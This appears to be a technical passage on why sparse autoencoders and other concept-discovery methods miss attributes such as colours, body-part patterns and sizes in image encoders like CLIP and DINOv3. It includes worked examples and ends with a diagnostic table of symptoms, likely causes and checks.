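In large image encoders, a probe can also read attributes that account for little of the variance in the embeddings. On 3D Shapes, Kutluozen and colleagues could read the colours, size and viewing angle from CLIP's embeddings with an average R² of 0.96, but together these properties explained only 15% of the variance. The 40 facial attributes of CelebA explained 19% for CLIP and 17% for DINOv3. On drawn scenes, the probe's R² for positions rose from 0.86 with the smallest of three DINOv3 networks to 0.91 with the largest, while the positions' share of the variance fell from 26% to 17%. A larger encoder may therefore improve the probe's score while making the attribute harder to discover.

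One can test this explanation by calculating each attribute's reverse R² and checking whether the attributes with low values are the ones the method misses. One can then remove the few strongest directions from the embeddings and run the method again. If the missing attribute appears, its small share of the variance was probably the cause.

### The attribute is rare

A rare attribute contributes little variance and gives a method few examples to learn from. When Stein and colleagues tested their own method, CCE, on CLEVR, its direction for "red" got worse as they deleted more red objects. They tried this with only one colour and one method, but the network and the remaining pictures stayed the same, so the change in the mix of pictures must have caused the decline.

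Ordinary k-means shows how this can happen. Merging two groups of n₁ and n₂ objects, whose centres are a distance d apart, adds this much to the total squared error:

added error = d² × n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)

Suppose a collection has 300 red, 300 green and 300 blue objects, the blue ones come in two equally common shades, and the method can form only three clusters. If d² is 4 between colours and 1 between the two shades, merging red with green would add 600 to the error, while splitting blue by shade would reduce it by only 75, so the method gives each colour its own cluster. With only 10 red objects, merging them with the green ones would add 39, so the method merges them and splits the blue ones instead. Red loses its own cluster when there are fewer than 20 red objects.

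On CUB, Klotz and colleagues found an apparent case of the same problem. None of the four photographs that most activated the latents matched to "purple underparts" showed a bird with that attribute. Very few birds in the collection have it, and the team suggests that this is why the SAE did not learn a separate latent for it.

The SAE was also small. It had 256 latents for 312 attributes, and with 32 active per photograph, the average latent fired on one photograph in eight, or about 1,470 in the full collection. If a latent that fired this often included all 50 examples of a rare attribute, its F1 would still be below 0.07. Some latents fire much less often than the average, so this doesn't prove that the dictionary was too small. Klotz and colleagues also don't give the probe's score for purple underparts. A probe needs examples too, so its score may also have been low.

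A simple experiment is to repeat the photographs that show the rare attribute in the method's training set until the attribute is as common as one the method finds. Any improvement helps diagnose the failure, but it shouldn't count towards the method's score because the experiment uses the labels. If the method still doesn't find the attribute, the next thing to try is a larger dictionary.

### The concept finds the colour but not the body part

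The same SAE's latents for "orange upperparts" matched the colour but not its location on the bird, since three of their four top photographs showed birds with orange underparts.

Klotz and colleagues gave their SAEs one embedding per photograph. Suppose that such an embedding were simply the sum of a direction for each thing in the picture. A bird with an orange back and a grey belly would then have the embedding

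orange + grey + back + belly

and so would a bird with a grey back and an orange belly. Neither a discovery method nor a probe could tell them apart.

Real embeddings keep some information about which attribute belongs to which place, but it can be weak. Kutluozen and colleagues drew pictures of two cartoon faces and trained probes to read each face's properties from DINOv3. No property had an R² above about 0.45, although many had been easy to read from pictures of a single face. A probe that does well on "orange upperparts" may therefore be combining the colour with clues to the species. A discovery method is more likely to return a concept for orange in general than one for orange upperparts, because the general concept helps reconstruct more of the photographs.

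One can quickly check this by using CUB's other labels to create a new one, "orange anywhere", that is positive if any part of the bird is labelled orange. If the concept matches this label much better than it matches "orange upperparts", it represents the colour regardless of where it appears on the bird.

Methods that use patches keep the place because each embedding comes from a known square of the image. These are invented scores from a concept for orange:

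| Bird | Patches on the back | Patches on the belly | Highest score in the photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange back, grey belly | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Grey back, orange belly | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The scores for patches on the back separate the two birds, but the highest score in each photograph doesn't. Extracting concepts from patches is therefore not enough if the matching then discards the patches' positions. CUB's recorded part locations can be used to find the score at the back. This gives the method extra human information, so the probe that sets the ceiling should get the same patches.

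Patch embeddings are not completely local either, because the layers of a vision transformer pass information between patches. The embedding of a patch on a grey back may contain some trace of the orange belly. A small part may also cover only one or two patches.

### Merging and splitting

Attributes that usually occur together may end up in one concept. Suppose that 100 photographs show white birds with hooked bills, five show white birds with other bills, and five show hooked bills on birds of other colours. Separate latents for "white" and "hooked bill" would activate 210 times, but one merged latent would activate only 110 times. If the two directions have equal length and are at right angles, the merged latent reconstructs the first 100 photographs perfectly and removes half of the squared error in the other ten. An SAE with a limited number of active latents may well benefit from merging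 them.

The merged latent would also match "white" with an F1 of 0.98, so the problem would be hard to detect from the matching score. In a collection with 50 photographs of both attributes together and 50 of each attribute alone, its F1 would fall to 0.80, while a probe trained on that collection could still separate the two. Photographs that show only one of the attributes are therefore the most useful for detecting a merged concept. If the collection has too few of them, edited pairs can serve the same purpose.

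Splitting and absorption have the opposite symptom, high precision and low recall. With absorption, the missed examples tend to belong to a few groups, such as egrets. If two or three latents together score much better than one on held-out photographs, the attribute is probably spread over several latents. A smaller dictionary or a Matryoshka SAE may capture it in a single latent.

A larger dictionary doesn't always separate concepts that people consider distinct. When Klotz and colleagues matched latents to "horse" in an SAE with 256 latents, the best single latent had a dog among its top four images, while the top four for a coalition of latents were all horses. With 2,048 latents, the single latent and the coalition each had two errors in their top four, one image with a bench and one with a dog. Four images are too few to rank dictionary sizes, but they show why it is worth looking at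 errors individually.

### Gaps between neighbouring patches

With patches, a concept can also split within a single photograph. Mencattini and colleagues attributed this in October 2026 to the SAE's assumption that patches are independent. That assumption is clearly wrong for DINOv2, where a patch's neighbours predicted its embedding better than the same number of random patches from the same image did.

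On ADE20K, the best latents of an ordinary TopK SAE averaged 57.5% of the linear probe's F1, and those of the team's Spatial-SAE averaged 65.4%. The Spatial-SAE's latents also followed the images' outlined regions more closely.

The improvement closes less than a fifth of the gap to the probe, so most of the shortfall must have other causes or need a better remedy. The evidence that the neighbour terms themselves help is stronger on artificial data with known concepts, where the Spatial-SAE recovered concepts better than an ordinary SAE in 288 of 300 settings. It also beat an otherwise identical version without those terms by up to 6.9 percentage points of F1.

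An activation map shows whether fragmentation is a problem for a particular attribute. If the latent for "striped" is active on only some patches of an evenly striped belly, and other latents are active on the rest, a spatial method is worth trying. Fragmentation can't explain the low scores that Klotz and colleagues found on CUB, because their SAEs never processed separate patches.

### Attributes that lie along a circle or a line

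Hues blend into one another in a loop, and an image model can represent them as a circle rather than a single direction. For *The Latent Color Subspace* (2026), researchers passed 400 plain-coloured images through the encoder of FLUX.1, an image generator, and applied PCA to the outputs. Three components accounted for all of the variance. One ran from light to dark, and the other two arranged the hues in a circle, with stronger colours further from the centre. An ordinary classifier may arrange colours differently, and photographs of birds vary in much more than colour.

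A probe can choose whichever direction around the circle best fits the label "orange", but a discovery method has to place its concepts without the label and may put them at red and yellow instead. *Emergence of unique hues from sparse coding of color in natural scenes* (2026) reports such a division in the responses of the eye's three types of colour receptor to natural scenes, with no neural network involved. A sparse dictionary of six concepts divided these responses into red, green, blue, yellow, black and white. Opposites such as red and green were not active together, but other pairs could be.

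If a network's latents divided colours in this way, orange would activate both "red" and "yellow". Joining the two latents with OR would match orange poorly, because it would also include every purely red or purely yellow bird. Requiring both to be active would work better, although a bird with a red head and a yellow belly could still be a false positive.

Size raises a similar problem on a line. These two invented latents switch on above different lengths:

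| Size | Latent A: over 9 inches | Latent B: over 16 inches |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Off | Off |
| Medium | On | Off |
| Large | On | On |

Latent B matches "large" perfectly, but no latent fires only on small birds. A probe can detect "small" by giving latent A a negative weight, while a matching rule based only on where latents fire will report a failure. "Medium" requires A to be on and B to be off, which a coalition joined by OR can't express. A linear probe may also have difficulty with "medium".

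The most direct study of how SAEs handle such structures dates from April. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three outcomes. (A manifold here is a curve or curved surface along which a concept varies.)

- **Capture:** A small, fixed group of latents represents the whole curve. For a circle, two directions span the plane it lies in.
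- **Shattering:** Each latent covers a different stretch of the curve, and latents for different stretches rarely fire together.
- **Dilution:** Many overlapping latents fire at each point, and no small group represents the whole curve.

Bhalla and colleagues first trained TopK SAEs on artificial embeddings made from 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres and spirals. The SAEs captured the shapes best with about four active latents. They tended to shatter the shapes when fewer latents were active and diluted them when more were.

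They then trained five types of SAE on the language model Llama 3.1, where colours, dates and temperatures form curved structures. None of the SAEs captured these compactly. Among the latents that responded to years, some followed the decade, while others fired on years with the same last digit. Reconstruction of a curve kept improving as the team added latents, even when they far outnumbered the dimensions the curve occupied.

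These results come from text, so they show only that the problem is plausible for images. Shattering may not count as a failure in an attribute test, because the label "yellow", like a latent, covers one stretch of the colour circle. A latent that covers the same stretch would match the label perfectly. The match is worse if the latents' boundaries differ from the label's, for example if one latent covers greenish yellows and another covers yellows and light oranges.

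Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that belong to the same curve by estimating whether each pair tends to fire together (a positive link) or exclude each other (a negative link), after accounting for the other latents. Positive links suggest capture, negative links suggest shattering, and a mixture suggests dilution. In a small test with three latents each for colours, days and temperatures, these links grouped the latents correctly, while the similarity of their directions did not. The team describes this grouping as a workaround, because latents that respond to several things obscure the pattern.

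Varying the attribute directly is easier with images. In 3D Shapes, one can plot a latent's average activation against object colour or size. A narrow peak suggests that the latent covers one range of hues or sizes, while a steady rise suggests a graded direction with an arbitrary threshold. A probe that predicts hue numerically should predict its sine and cosine rather than a single number. Kutluozen and colleagues used a single number from 0 to 1 for the skin hue of their cartoon faces, and the predictions went wrong near both ends, which represent the same colour.

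### From symptom to cause

One attribute can have several of these problems. Purple underparts, for example, are rare, confined to one part of the bird, and probably account for little variance. It therefore helps to change one thing at a time, starting with checks that only rescore existing concepts, which take much less work than rerunning the discovery method.

| Attribute type | Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
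|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of a whole object | Concepts match shapes and coloured shapes, but not colours | Colour accounts for little variance | Calculate reverse R²; remove the strongest directions and rerun |
| In-between colour, such as orange | Only red and yellow have good matches | The method divides the colour circle differently from the labels | Require both latents to fire; plot activation against hue |
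| Colour or pattern of one part | False alarms show it on another part | One embedding per image loses the place | Score against "anywhere on the bird"; use patches at the part |
| Size | "Large" has a match, but "small" or "medium" doesn't | Sizes lie along a line | Let inactive latents count as evidence; plot activation against size |
| Shape | The match is good, but the concept also fires when only a companion attribute is present | Two attributes have merged | Score photographs with only one of them; use edited pairs |
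| Pattern | Precision is high and recall is low | Splitting or absorption | Allow up to three latents; try a smaller dictionary |
| Texture or pattern over a large area | The activation map has gaps | The SAE treats patches as independent | Compare with a Spatial-SAE |
| Any rare attribute | The top photographs don't show it | Too few examples or too few latents | Repeat its photographs in training; enlarge the dictionary |
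| Any type | The top photographs show it but lack the label | Wrong labels | Relabel a sample |
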